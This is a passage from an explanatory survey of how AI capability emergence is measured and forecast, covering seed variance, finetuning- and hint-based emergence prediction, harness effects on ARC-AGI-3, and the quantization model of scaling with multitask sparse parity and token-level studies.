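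Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the groups came from the all-or-nothing scoring of answers, as the mirage argument would suggest. When they measured loss on the MMLU answers instead, the runs in the 10% mixture still formed separate groups, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The runs in the 5% mixture also formed groups by loss, which weren't visible in the accuracy scores because those were all close to zero. Loss on ordinary text showed no groups, so the division wasn't a general effect of some runs having trained badly.

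At the 10% mixture, all runs of the larger model scored around 25% or above. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to model size. But they trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so some of the difference may come from the extra training.

These runs only approximate independent pretraining. All 80 versions of a model inherit most of their starting weights from Alibaba's single training run of that model, including much of what they know about the 57 topics. The random values affect only the layers closest to the output, which may be why the runs differ mainly in how they answer. Models trained from scratch might differ more, because their subject knowledge could vary too, or less, because full pretraining gives a model many more chances to learn the format. The experiment shows that a large part of an MMLU score can depend on chance in this setting,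 but forecasters can't use it to estimate how often a company's next model would land in either group.

### Moving the point of emergence by finetuning

Test conditions raise a similar problem. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get an ability out of a model, such as choosing the prompt, adding worked examples or providing tools. Evaluators can also finetune the model, which means training it a little more on examples of the task.

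Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that weaker models rise above chance on a task if researchers finetune them on it first. By emergence they mean the point where a score begins to rise above chance as models improve. They measure a model's progress by its pretraining loss L and describe the score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

The score stays at a floor B until the loss drops to E, the point of emergence, and then rises in a straight line with slope A. Finetuning on more examples moves E to a higher loss, so weaker models pass it. Snell and colleagues found that this shift follows a regular curve,

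E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of finetuning examples and k, α and C are constants they fit to the data. To predict emergence without finetuning, they extend the curve down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a set of openly available models. They fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which were at or near chance on all four benchmarks. Then they compared the prediction with the point where scores actually rose in the full set, which included models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. GSM8K consists of school math word problems, CommonsenseQA of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and CoLA of sentences that a model must judge as grammatical or not. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which they removed the later checkpoints to see how far ahead the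 method still worked.

| Benchmark | Predicted loss at emergence | Actual loss at emergence | Furthest successful prediction, in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times ahead |

Snell and colleagues count a prediction as successful if it is within 0.1 of the actual loss. That margin may be less strict than it sounds, because a small error in loss can mean a large error in model size. In a separate forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, they predicted that LLaMA 2 models would begin to succeed at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta did not release a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

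The method also depends on having enough checkpoints close to the rise. CommonsenseQA had the most accurate prediction in the table, but when Snell and colleagues removed the last checkpoint, the error rose from 0.003 to 0.985. For GSM8K, the prediction narrowly failed with three checkpoints removed but succeeded again with four removed, which they attributed to noise.

Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether finetuning brings out an ability the model already had or speeds up the learning of a new one. On MMLU, giving the models five worked examples instead of none hardly moved the point of emergence, while even a very restricted form of finetuning moved it about as far as full finetuning did. Finetuning on a few hundred examples might mainly teach the model MMLU's format. That explanation is less convincing for GSM8K, where finetuning also moved the point of emergence, because the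 model has to work out a number.

If finetuning brings out an existing ability, the weaker models already had the capability and the ordinary test didn't detect it. If finetuning teaches something new, the tested unit includes the extra training. A forecaster can avoid deciding which is true by giving separate predictions for models with and without finetuning.

### Hints instead of finetuning

A more recent paper, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), treats the work of Snell and colleagues as one case of making a task easier by degrees. Its own method does not change the model's weights. Instead, the evaluator gives the model part of a worked solution, or mixes the model's next-token scores with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. Small models that score near zero without help begin to succeed as the hints increase. The researchers fit one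 curve to model size and amount of help together, then use it to predict a large model's score with no help.

On GSM8K, van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of one trained with 10²³, which is a thousand times as much compute rather than four times. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. But they predicted a score rather than a point of emergence, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. Hints also require a correct worked solution for every problem, which may be hard to get for abilities that no current model or evaluator has.

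The random seed mattered here too. The average error across nine forecasts was 3.3 percentage points with three runs at each of the smaller compute budgets, compared with 10.2 with only the original run at each. But the model with 10²³ operations was trained only once, so the accuracy of the forecast depended partly on how typical that run was.

### One model, two harnesses

Test conditions still make a large difference for the most advanced models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to play without instructions, working out the rules and the goal for itself. Evaluators need a harness to run such a test. This is the software that passes the game to the model, returns the model's moves and controls what information carries over between moves.

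*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September 2026, reports results for OpenAI's newest model under two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit its context window.

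The two best scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works on a problem before it answers. The gap is still large when the setting is the same. The scores were 62.7% and 98.6% at the maximum level, and 35.2% and 96.7% at "none".

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect five weeks earlier. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed its history. With the official harness, the model had to work out the game again after every move, and once the record grew too long, it could no longer see its oldest moves. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also support this finding.

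Whether the Standard harness understates the ability depends on what one wants to know. ARC Prize uses it to compare models under the same conditions, and argues that a future model with general intelligence should solve the games with it. A company that wants to know what Astra can do in a product would learn more from the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI's products keep the model's reasoning in a similar way.

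Comparing scores from different harnesses gives a false picture of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had published, between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is about eight times Sol's score, while the repeated comparison implied almost thirteen times.

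### Stating the run and the elicitation

"The next model will pass MMLU" is too vague to be a forecast. A usable forecast might be that a particular company's next model will answer at least 70% of the questions correctly, with five worked examples in the prompt, no finetuning, and the letter it rates most probable counted as its answer. Someone interested in the knowledge rather than the format could also predict the score on the same questions without lettered options. For a test like ARC-AGI-3, the forecast would also have to specify the harness.

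The forecaster then has to choose between predicting one run and giving a probability over runs. If some runs succeed and others fail, the average score may not match any actual model. A forecast is more informative if it gives the chance that a run succeeds, such as 30%, and the score a successful run would get. A single failure doesn't refute such a forecast. Testing it requires either repeated runs, which are affordable only for small models, or a record of many similar forecasts that shows whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

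The choice also matters in practice. Suppose five companies each train one model, and each run has a 30% chance of producing a dangerous ability. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one model has the ability is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The true figure could be lower, because companies use similar data and methods and their results are probably linked. A government that wants to know when the ability will first exist anywhere needs the chance that at least one model has it, while a company deciding whether to train its own model needs the 30%. Both also need to know whether the estimate assumes finetuning, since anyone with access to a model's weights can finetune it after release.

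## Multitask sparse parity: the sub-skill as the unit in a toy model

A benchmark such as MMLU mixes many kinds of knowledge, and its score doesn't show which questions a model should start to get right at the same size. To predict that, a forecaster needs a smaller unit and a theory of when networks acquire it. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed both in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They wanted to explain how a model's loss can fall smoothly while some of its abilities appear suddenly. They suggested that a network learns a huge number of small skills, each in a single step, and that the loss looks smooth because it averages over all of them.

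They call these skills quanta, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum might be the ability to retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. To test the idea, they built an artificial task in which they knew every skill in advance.

### The quantization hypothesis

Michaud and colleagues set out the hypothesis as three informal conjectures:

- Many prediction problems break down into a list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge. A network either has or hasn't learned each one, and its performance depends on which ones it has.
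- Some quanta reduce loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Larger networks get further down the same ordered list, which they call the Q Sequence.
- The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

The second conjecture is the most useful to a forecaster. If all well-trained networks learn the same skills in the same order, the number of skills a network has learned, n, is enough to describe what it can do.

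The scaling law then follows in a few steps. Number the skills from the most to the least used. The share of examples that need skill k is

p_k = k^−(α+1) ÷ ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. With α = 0.4, about 32% of examples need the most common skill, 1.3% need the tenth and 0.05% need the hundredth.

Suppose the loss on an example is b before the network learns the skill it needs and a afterwards. A network with the first n skills then has an average loss of

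a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of examples that need a skill the network still lacks. It is roughly n^−α ÷ (α ζ(α+1)), because the area under the curve k^−(α+1) to the right of n is n^−α ÷ α. So the reducible loss, the part above a, is proportional to n^−α. With α = 0.4, learning twice as many skills cuts this loss by 24%, and learning ten times as many cuts it by 60%.

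To get a scaling law for parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters can then hold about N/C skills, so its reducible loss is proportional to N^−α.

For data, they assume that a network needs at least τ examples of a skill to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of skill k, so the last skill the network learns is skill n, where D × p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)) and the reducible loss proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, the exponent is 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data. Data has the smaller exponent because each new skill is rarer than the last, so doubling the number of skills takes twice the parameters but 2.6 times the data.

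Loss scales with training steps by the same exponent as with data if the time a network needs to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill appears. The derivation doesn't depend much on every skill reducing the loss by the same amount. In one variant, rarer skills start with a higher loss, and the result is still close to a power law when n is large.

### Five hundred parity problems

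In the artificial task, called multitask sparse parity, each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits, the control bits, is set to 1, and the position of that bit determines which of 500 subtasks the network must do. Each subtask has its own three positions among the remaining 100 bits. The right answer is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose control bit 7 is on and subtask 7 uses positions 12, 40 and 85. If those positions contain 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0. The network has to discover the positions from examples, and there are 161,700 possible sets of three. Finding two of the three doesn't help, because the answer still depends on the third bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Parity therefore suits a theory in which a network either has a skill or lacks it. Barak and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that a network's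 loss on a single problem of this kind stays flat for a while and then drops sharply.

Michaud and colleagues drew the subtasks with power-law frequencies, using α = 0.4. The most common subtask makes up about 34% of the data and the rarest about one example in 17,000, so a batch of 20,000 examples contains it about once. They trained simple networks with one hidden layer, varying its width from 10 to 500 neurons. In separate experiments, they varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

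Individual subtasks showed emergence, meaning here a sharp rise in performance, both across networks of different sizes and during a single training run. Below a certain number of parameters or amount of data, a network didn't learn a given subtask at all, and above it the loss on that subtask fell to about zero. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Because the drops came at different points, the average loss fell smoothly, approximately as a power law. The curves for parameters were noisier than those for data, possibly because the random starting weights affect which subtasks a small network learns.

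The measured exponents didn't match the theory exactly. With α = 0.4, loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45, while the theory predicts 0.29. One reason is that the network learned rare subtasks faster than expected. A subtask that came up a tenth as often took about 6.5 times as long to learn, not 10. That alone would raise the predicted exponent to only 0.35. Some of the remaining gap may come from having 500 subtasks instead of infinitely many, since the loss reaches zero once the network has learned them all.

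### Three benchmarks made from the same skills

The theory makes it possible to see how the choice of items affects a benchmark's curve when the networks and the scoring stay the same. Take the endless list of skills with α = 0.4, and suppose that a network always gets an item right if it has the skills the item needs and always gets it wrong otherwise. Three examiners now each make a benchmark:

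- The narrow benchmark has one item for each of the skills ranked 90 to 110.
- The spread benchmark has one item for each of the skills ranked 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300.
- Every item on the combined benchmark needs all six of the skills in the spread benchmark.

| Skills learned | Narrow | Spread | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 89 | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| 100 | 52% | 83% | 0% |
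| 110 | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| 299 | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| 300 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The narrow benchmark score rises from 0 to 100% while parameters increase 1.22-fold (110/90), or while data increases about 1.3-fold (1.22^1.4). Over the same interval, the reducible loss falls by only about 8%, so someone watching the loss would see nothing unusual. If each new model were twice as large as the last, there would be about a 70% chance that no model fell inside the interval, in which case the score would jump from 0 to 100% between consecutive models.

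The 8% figure applies to an endless list of subtasks. In the actual task, which has 500 subtasks, the same 21 skills account for about 16% of the remaining loss because fewer rare skills are left to learn.

The score on the spread benchmark rises in six steps over a 300-fold increase in parameters or about a 2,900-fold increase in data. Each skill it tests is about three times further down the list than the one before, so the steps are evenly spaced on the usual logarithmic axis and the score seems to climb steadily. But the network learns each skill as suddenly as it learns those in the narrow benchmark.

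Michaud and colleagues use this idea to explain why performance on some BIG-bench tasks improves gradually, while other tasks have high breakthroughness, the measure of sudden improvement described earlier. They suggest that performance improves gradually when a task's quanta are far apart in the Q Sequence, and suddenly when they are close together or when the task is monogenic, meaning it depends on a single quantum.

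The combined benchmark doesn't fit this explanation. Its skills are as far apart as those in the spread benchmark, but its score stays at zero until the network learns skill 300 and then jumps to 100%. The explanation works only if each skill raises the score by itself. When an item needs several skills at once, the score doesn't rise until the network learns the rarest one, even if it has already learned the others. A forecaster needs to know both which skills a benchmark uses and how its items combine them.

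### What the theory predicts and what it assumes

The theory uses a skill's frequency to predict its place in the order of learning and the scale at which a network should acquire it. With α = 0.4, a skill that comes up a tenth as often as another should need ten times as much data and about five times as many parameters. Michaud and colleagues suggest that people could forecast future capabilities this way if they could estimate how often a skill would help predict the training text.

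In the parity task, the experimenters know that frequency because they chose it. They also defined the 500 units before training and made them independent and equally hard. No such list of units exists for language, and researchers who search for quanta in language models are trying to recover one.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They accept that treating scaling as a smooth process might be simpler. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports models that gradually learn "quiet" internal features before they suddenly master a whole task. A sudden rise in a subtask's score therefore doesn't prove that the learning behind it happened in one step.

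*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the hypothesis for typically treating skills as separate contributions that add up, which leaves out how one skill depends on another.

### An exact solution

In the 2023 theory, a network learns each skill suddenly, but the theory doesn't derive this from how networks train. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) supplies that derivation, using a simplified model of the parity task that can be solved exactly.

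They gave their model a ready-made function for each subtask, which returns the right parity for that subtask and zero for every other. The model only has to learn how strongly to use each function. That strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, which imitates a network with two layers. When both numbers are small, each one improves slowly because its effect depends on the other. As they grow, they speed each other up, and the strength rises along an S-shaped curve until the skill is complete:

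strength after time T = 1 ÷ (1 + (1/r − 1) × e^(−c × p_k × T)),

where r is the starting strength as a share of the final strength, c is a constant that includes the learning rate, and p_k is again the skill's frequency. Time appears only in the product p_k × T, so a skill that comes up half as often follows the same curve but takes twice as long.

According to the formula, a skill that starts at a thousandth of its full strength goes from 10% to 90% of it while training time increases 1.9-fold. That increase is small compared with the range of training times across the whole list of skills, but larger than the 1.3-fold gap between skills 90 and 110. So if the examiner measured strength instead of counting right answers, the narrow benchmark would rise less steeply than the table suggests.

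A real network has to learn the parity functions, so Nam and colleagues adjusted their model using a network trained on one skill. That network learned about 22 times more slowly than the original formula implied. With this correction, the model predicted when a network trained on five skills would begin to learn each of them. They made similar adjustments for data and network size, and found that a network needed about 800 examples and four hidden neurons per skill.

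These numbers replace the unspecified τ and C in the 2023 theory. In the five-skill experiment, α was 0.6, so the most common skill made up 59% of the data and the least common made up 4.5%. If each skill takes 800 examples to learn, a network would need about 1,350 training examples in total to learn the most common skill and about 17,700 to learn the least common.

The solution gives the same exponents for parameters, data and training time as the 2023 theory, and adds one for compute. Learning N skills takes training time proportional to N^(α+1). If compute is network size multiplied by training time, it grows as N^(α+2), so the reducible loss falls as compute^(−α/(α+2)). With α = 0.4, the exponent is 0.17.

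Real networks took longer to finish learning a skill than the solution predicts, because their hidden neurons learned at different speeds. Small networks also sometimes learned a rare skill instead of a more common one, which breaks the fixed order that the theory relies on.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern without using parity in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. They analysed a network that learns to imitate another network. It picks up the other network's neurons one by one in abrupt transitions, yet the total error falls smoothly. Like multitask sparse parity, however, this setting has separate components whose importance can follow a power law.

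### Skills that compete for training

The assumption that a skill's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam, a popular optimizer, to train a network on two parity tasks, one of which came up ten times as often as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn. The network began to improve quickly on it just after learning the common one, a pattern they call the Domino effect.

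Their explanation is that the two tasks compete. The simplest optimizer changes each parameter in proportion to the error signal, so the network learns a rare skill slowly throughout training. Adam rescales the signal, so the common skill determines the direction of most changes until the network has learned it, and then almost all of the training effort goes to the rare skill.

In the extreme case, the model learns skills one after another and each takes the same time, so learning n skills takes time proportional to n. The loss then falls with training steps at an exponent of α, which is 0.4 in the parity task. This is closer to the measured 0.45 than the original prediction of 0.29. When Liu and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with different Adam settings, the exponents changed, and with the best-performing settings they mostly fell between the two predictions.

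The spread benchmark's six steps would take a 2,900-fold increase in training steps under the original theory but only a 300-fold increase under the Domino effect. For the narrow benchmark, the increase would only fall from 1.3-fold to 1.2-fold.

Liu and colleagues also compared the predictions with DeepMind's Chinchilla language models. The published parameter exponent was 0.34, and a later reanalysis found the same value. From that exponent, the 2023 theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and the Domino effect predicts 0.34. The published data exponent, 0.28, is closer to the 2023 theory's prediction, but the reanalysis found 0.37, which is closer to the Domino effect's, so the comparison can't yet show which prediction is more accurate.

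### Skills that build on other skills

The clearest evidence against treating skills as independent comes from *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025), a follow-up co-written by two of the original researchers. It changed the parity task so that several control bits could be on at once. Each of four basic subtasks was to compute the parity of 4 bits, and a composite subtask was to compute the parity of all 16.

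The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the basic and composite subtasks, and 27 learned the composite one. They trained another 40 on the composite subtask alone, with the same number of composite examples per batch, and none learned it. Seeing more examples of a skill therefore isn't always enough, because a network may first need to learn simpler skills it can build on. The network's shape also mattered, since only 19 of 40 networks learned the composite subtask with one hidden layer instead of two. The researchers caution that the task is contrived and that they don't know how strong such effects are in real data.

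Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, drop the assumption of equal cost as well. They argue that a network should next learn the available skill with the highest value of

demand ÷ conditional complexity.

Demand is the share of examples that require the skill, and conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network has already learned. For example, computing x⁸ directly may be hard to learn even if every example requires it, but a network that has learned to square a number can compute x⁸ by squaring three times.

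With 64 independent parity tasks, Minniti and colleagues found the same pattern as the 2023 experiment. The average loss took 22.6 times as long to transition as the loss on a typical single task, and networks generally learned more frequent tasks earlier.

They then built tasks that need two skills, one parity that only that task uses and another that all the tasks share. The right answer is 0 only if both parities are 1. A network that has learned neither parity can still learn that the answer is 1 three times in four, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fifty-fifty guess. If it then learns one of the parities, it can determine the answer half the time, and the loss falls to 0.5 bits. The loss reaches zero when the network learns the other parity. In their experiment, the loss on one such task levelled off near 0.5 bits before falling to zero.

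In the 16-bit composite subtask, by contrast, a network that has learned three of the four basic parities still has to guess, so its loss on the composite stays at 1 bit. Whether the loss shows partial progress therefore depends on how the skills combine. On a task like this, replacing accuracy with a continuous metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, wouldn't show that the network had learned most of the skills it needed.

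The scaling laws also change if some skills need more parameters than others. If skill k needs parameters in proportion to k^δ, the parameter exponent falls from α to α/(1+δ). With δ = 1, the hundredth skill needs a hundred times as many parameters as the first. The narrow benchmark's rise would then require a 1.5-fold increase in parameters instead of 1.22-fold, and the spread benchmark's would require a 90,000-fold increase instead of 300-fold. Minniti and colleagues tested only the case where every skill needs the same number of parameters. In that case, the measured parameter exponents were within 6% of the predicted ones, and the data exponents were off by 10% to 27%.

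The training data can change which skills a network learns. In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues used pairs of tasks in which the harder "child" task could build on the simpler "parent" task. When child examples were only slightly more common than parent examples, networks learned the parent first. When child examples were five times as common, networks learned most of the child tasks before their parents, apparently learning them directly instead of building on the parent. The tasks were the same in both cases, so a list of tasks isn't enough to determine the quanta.

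Finally, Minniti and colleagues tried to find the units instead of choosing them in advance. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. They looked for groups of predictions that improved together during training and treated each group as a candidate quantum. They found 13 candidates, and a simpler model built from them chose the same next word as the original 84.7% of the time.

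The number 13 depended on a rule that ended the search when a new group explained less than 3% of the original variation. A finer analysis used 22 groups. The researchers no longer had to name the skills beforehand, but they still had to decide how finely to divide them, even for a task whose rules fit in a short computer program.

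## Skills recovered from a language model's own predictions

There is no list of the skills needed to predict ordinary text. If quanta exist in a language model, researchers have to find them by looking for tokens that the model learns at the same point in training or predicts in the same way. Michaud and colleagues tried both approaches in the 2023 paper that introduced quanta, and others have since repeated parts of that work with more training runs and different methods.

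### Loss on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text. They tested seven models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that convert tokens to and from the model's internal form. They ran the models on about 10 million tokens of text and recorded each model's loss on every token.

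Across the first six models, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so each doubling in model size cut the loss by about 6%. The largest model didn't fit the trend and was left out of the calculation.

The loss on single tokens behaved less regularly. For some tokens it hardly changed until a particular model size and then dropped, but for most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues called a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several, borrowing the terms from genetics, where one gene determines some traits and many genes influence others.

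Suppose a model has to predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is". A model that has learned only which words are common might give "Paris" a probability of 0.01%. One that predicts a city might give it 1%, and one that has learned the fact might give it 50%. The loss would fall from 9.2 to 4.6 to 0.7, and the two drops could occur at very different model sizes.

Unlike losses in the parity task, where a network either solves a subtask or guesses, the Pythia losses didn't fall into two groups. Losses near zero were the most common but added little to the average, which came mostly from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits. A loss in that range means the model gave the right token a probability between about 3% and 0.1%.

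Michaud and colleagues warn that chance could produce some of the sharp drops, because there was only one training run at each size. Zhao and colleagues' repeated runs showed that a series of single runs can jump even when the chance of success rises gradually, so a token could look monogenic by accident. Michaud and colleagues also chose extreme cases as their published examples, and among 10 million tokens, even rare accidents will produce many such cases.

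"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" acknowledges that the curves also leave open whether learning is discrete at all. The labels "monogenic" and "polygenic" assume that quanta exist, and any gradual curve fits the theory if we assume the token depends on many quanta. A single drop in loss doesn't prove that a token is monogenic, meaning that it depends on one quantum, because a token that needs several skills at once, like the 16-bit parity task, would also show one drop.

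### The same tokens in repeated runs

Repeating a training run can show how much of this is noise. For *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, changing the random seed and the data order. They measured the loss on a million tokens at 222 checkpoints in each run. Many tokens had sudden drops in loss, and some had sudden rises, when the model temporarily got worse at predicting them.

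These changes mostly recurred across training runs. Chang and colleagues compared each token's smoothed curve in one run with all the curves from another run. The same token's curve was typically a closer match than 99.93% of the others. The times at which models learned each token had a correlation of 0.84 between runs. Some of this agreement reflects word frequency, since models learn common tokens earlier in every run. But the result makes it unlikely that most sudden changes during training are due to the random seed. It doesn't show whether the same is true of the Pythia curves, which compare models of different sizes.

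Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, covered model size as well, with more than 110 runs and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token,

loss(a) = final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))],

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) rises from 0 to 1. Here a can be training steps, the amount of data or model size. The learning time τ marks the middle of the drop, and λ measures how abrupt it is.

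After Wang and colleagues lined up the curves by learning time, the drops had similar shapes. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer later. They used the typical shape of a drop and the spread of learning times to closely reconstruct how fast the total loss fell along all three axes. They also trained a model on data chosen for the tokens it was due to learn in a given period, and its loss fell 11% faster.

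This is evidence, from real text and fairly large models, that a smooth total can come from many separate drops. It is weaker evidence about quanta, because each fitted curve has only one midpoint, so a token that improves in three steps still gets a single learning time. With a small λ, the same formula can also describe a gradual decline. Wang and colleagues say they use the formula to find the main drop in a noisy curve and don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

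### Grouping tokens by gradient

Two tokens can have the same learning time for unrelated reasons. To group tokens by how the model predicts them, Michaud and colleagues used gradients. A token's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, showing how the loss on that token would change if someone adjusted the parameter slightly. If the model uses the same parameters to predict two tokens, their gradients should be similar. The method, called quanta discovery from gradients, has four steps:

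1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token.
2. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters.
3. Measure the angle θ between every pair of gradients and convert it into a similarity, 1 − θ/π. This is 1 for the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular directions and 0 for opposite ones.
4. Apply spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and divides the tokens into a chosen number of groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

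The calculation takes a lot of computation, because 10,000 tokens make about 50 million pairs and each gradient has millions of entries. Michaud and colleagues therefore used only the 19-million-parameter model and 10,000 tokens. They chose tokens that the model predicted with a probability above 90%, because it can't have a working method for tokens it gets wrong and because they thought easy tokens were more likely to be monogenic. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a phrase from earlier in the text.

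The published examples come from a division into 400 clusters, with an average of 25 tokens each. Many, but not all, of the clusters made sense. In most, the predicted token was the same each time and followed for the same kind of reason. Others were more abstract, such as a cluster for continuing a numbered sequence, where the correct number varied.

Michaud and colleagues chose to use 400 clusters, and they say there was no clear way to know the right number in advance. With fewer clusters, the method might group continuing a numbered list with counting up through dates, and with more, it might separate one-digit numbers from two-digit ones. Either grouping could look sensible to someone reading the examples, so the fact that a cluster looks sensible is only weak evidence that it matches a single quantum.

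The method also assigns each token to only one cluster, which treats every token as monogenic. Michaud and colleagues say this assumption is probably unrealistic, and their curves suggest that most tokens are polygenic.

### Cluster sizes and the predicted power law

Under the theory, if the loss falls with an exponent of 0.083, the frequencies of the quanta should follow a power law with a slope of about −1.08. If the clusters are quanta, a log-log plot of cluster size against rank should have the same slope.

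The graph changes with the number of clusters, so Michaud and colleagues plotted it for many cluster counts and measured the slope along the outer edge of all the curves together. The slope was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory.

The measured slope would also be consistent with very different theories. A slope of −1.04 implies that a model with ten times as many parameters has 9% less reducible loss, while a slope of −1.44 implies 64% less, and both are within 0.2 of the measurement. Michaud and colleagues also tested the method on the parity task, where they had set the slope to −1.4, and measured about −1.1. That error of 0.3 is nearly twice the gap between the measured and expected slopes for language.

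The number of clusters is also a problem. If an endless list of quanta follows the predicted power law, about 54% of predictions depend on a quantum ranked below the thousandth. Dividing the sample into 400 clusters must then group many quanta together, unless the small model has learned only the first few hundred. The scaling law also describes average loss, but the sample excludes the poorly predicted tokens that make up most of that loss.

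### Splitting a change in loss by direction

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), a method that allows one token to depend on several skills. POLCA uses the history of a training run to divide each change in a token's loss into parts.

Each training step moves the model's parameters slightly. With millions of parameters, one can think of this as a movement through a space with millions of dimensions, and split it into movements along chosen directions, much as a walk north-east splits into a part north and a part east. For a token and a direction, POLCA estimates

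change in loss ≈ slope × distance + ½ × curvature × distance²,

where slope and curvature describe how the token's loss varies along that direction, and distance is how far the model moved along it. Adding up these changes from the start of training gives the token's projected loss for that direction.

Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the directions at regular points in training. Each time, they find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, ignoring any part of that direction that earlier ones already cover. They discard directions along which the average projected loss rises over the whole run, because those may reflect the model bouncing back and forth. For each remaining direction, they group the tokens whose projected losses changed in similar ways during training. The clustering program determines the number of groups, but the researchers set the minimum group size.

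A made-up token shows how the parts can be sharp when the total is smooth:

| Period | Change along direction A | Change along direction B | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.9 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The loss falls by the same amount in each period. But nearly all of the improvement along direction A comes in the second period, when movement along direction B cancels most of it. Averaging over tokens can hide changes in the same way if a movement helps one group of tokens and harms another.

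### Carrying digits and predicting noun phrases

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a task with known skills. They trained a model with about 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers, and tracked the loss on 5,000 digits of its answers. To get a digit right, the model has to identify which position it is writing and determine whether to carry a 1 from the position before.

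Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss separated the positions fairly well but not the carries. The best cluster was 51% carries, which is little better than chance, since a 1 is carried into about 47% of the tens and hundreds digits when the numbers' digits are random. With POLCA, the best cluster was 97% carries, but POLCA had more chances to find a good cluster because it produced a separate set of clusters for each of up to 50 directions. The researchers had also picked the clustering settings that worked best on this task.

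They then looked for hidden breakthroughs, which they define as breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the average loss has levelled off. They found these in 36% of the POLCA clusters and in none of the clusters based on ordinary loss. They date each breakthrough to the point where the curve bends most sharply. Every curve has such a point, however slight the bend, so the 36% figure doesn't show how large the breakthroughs were.

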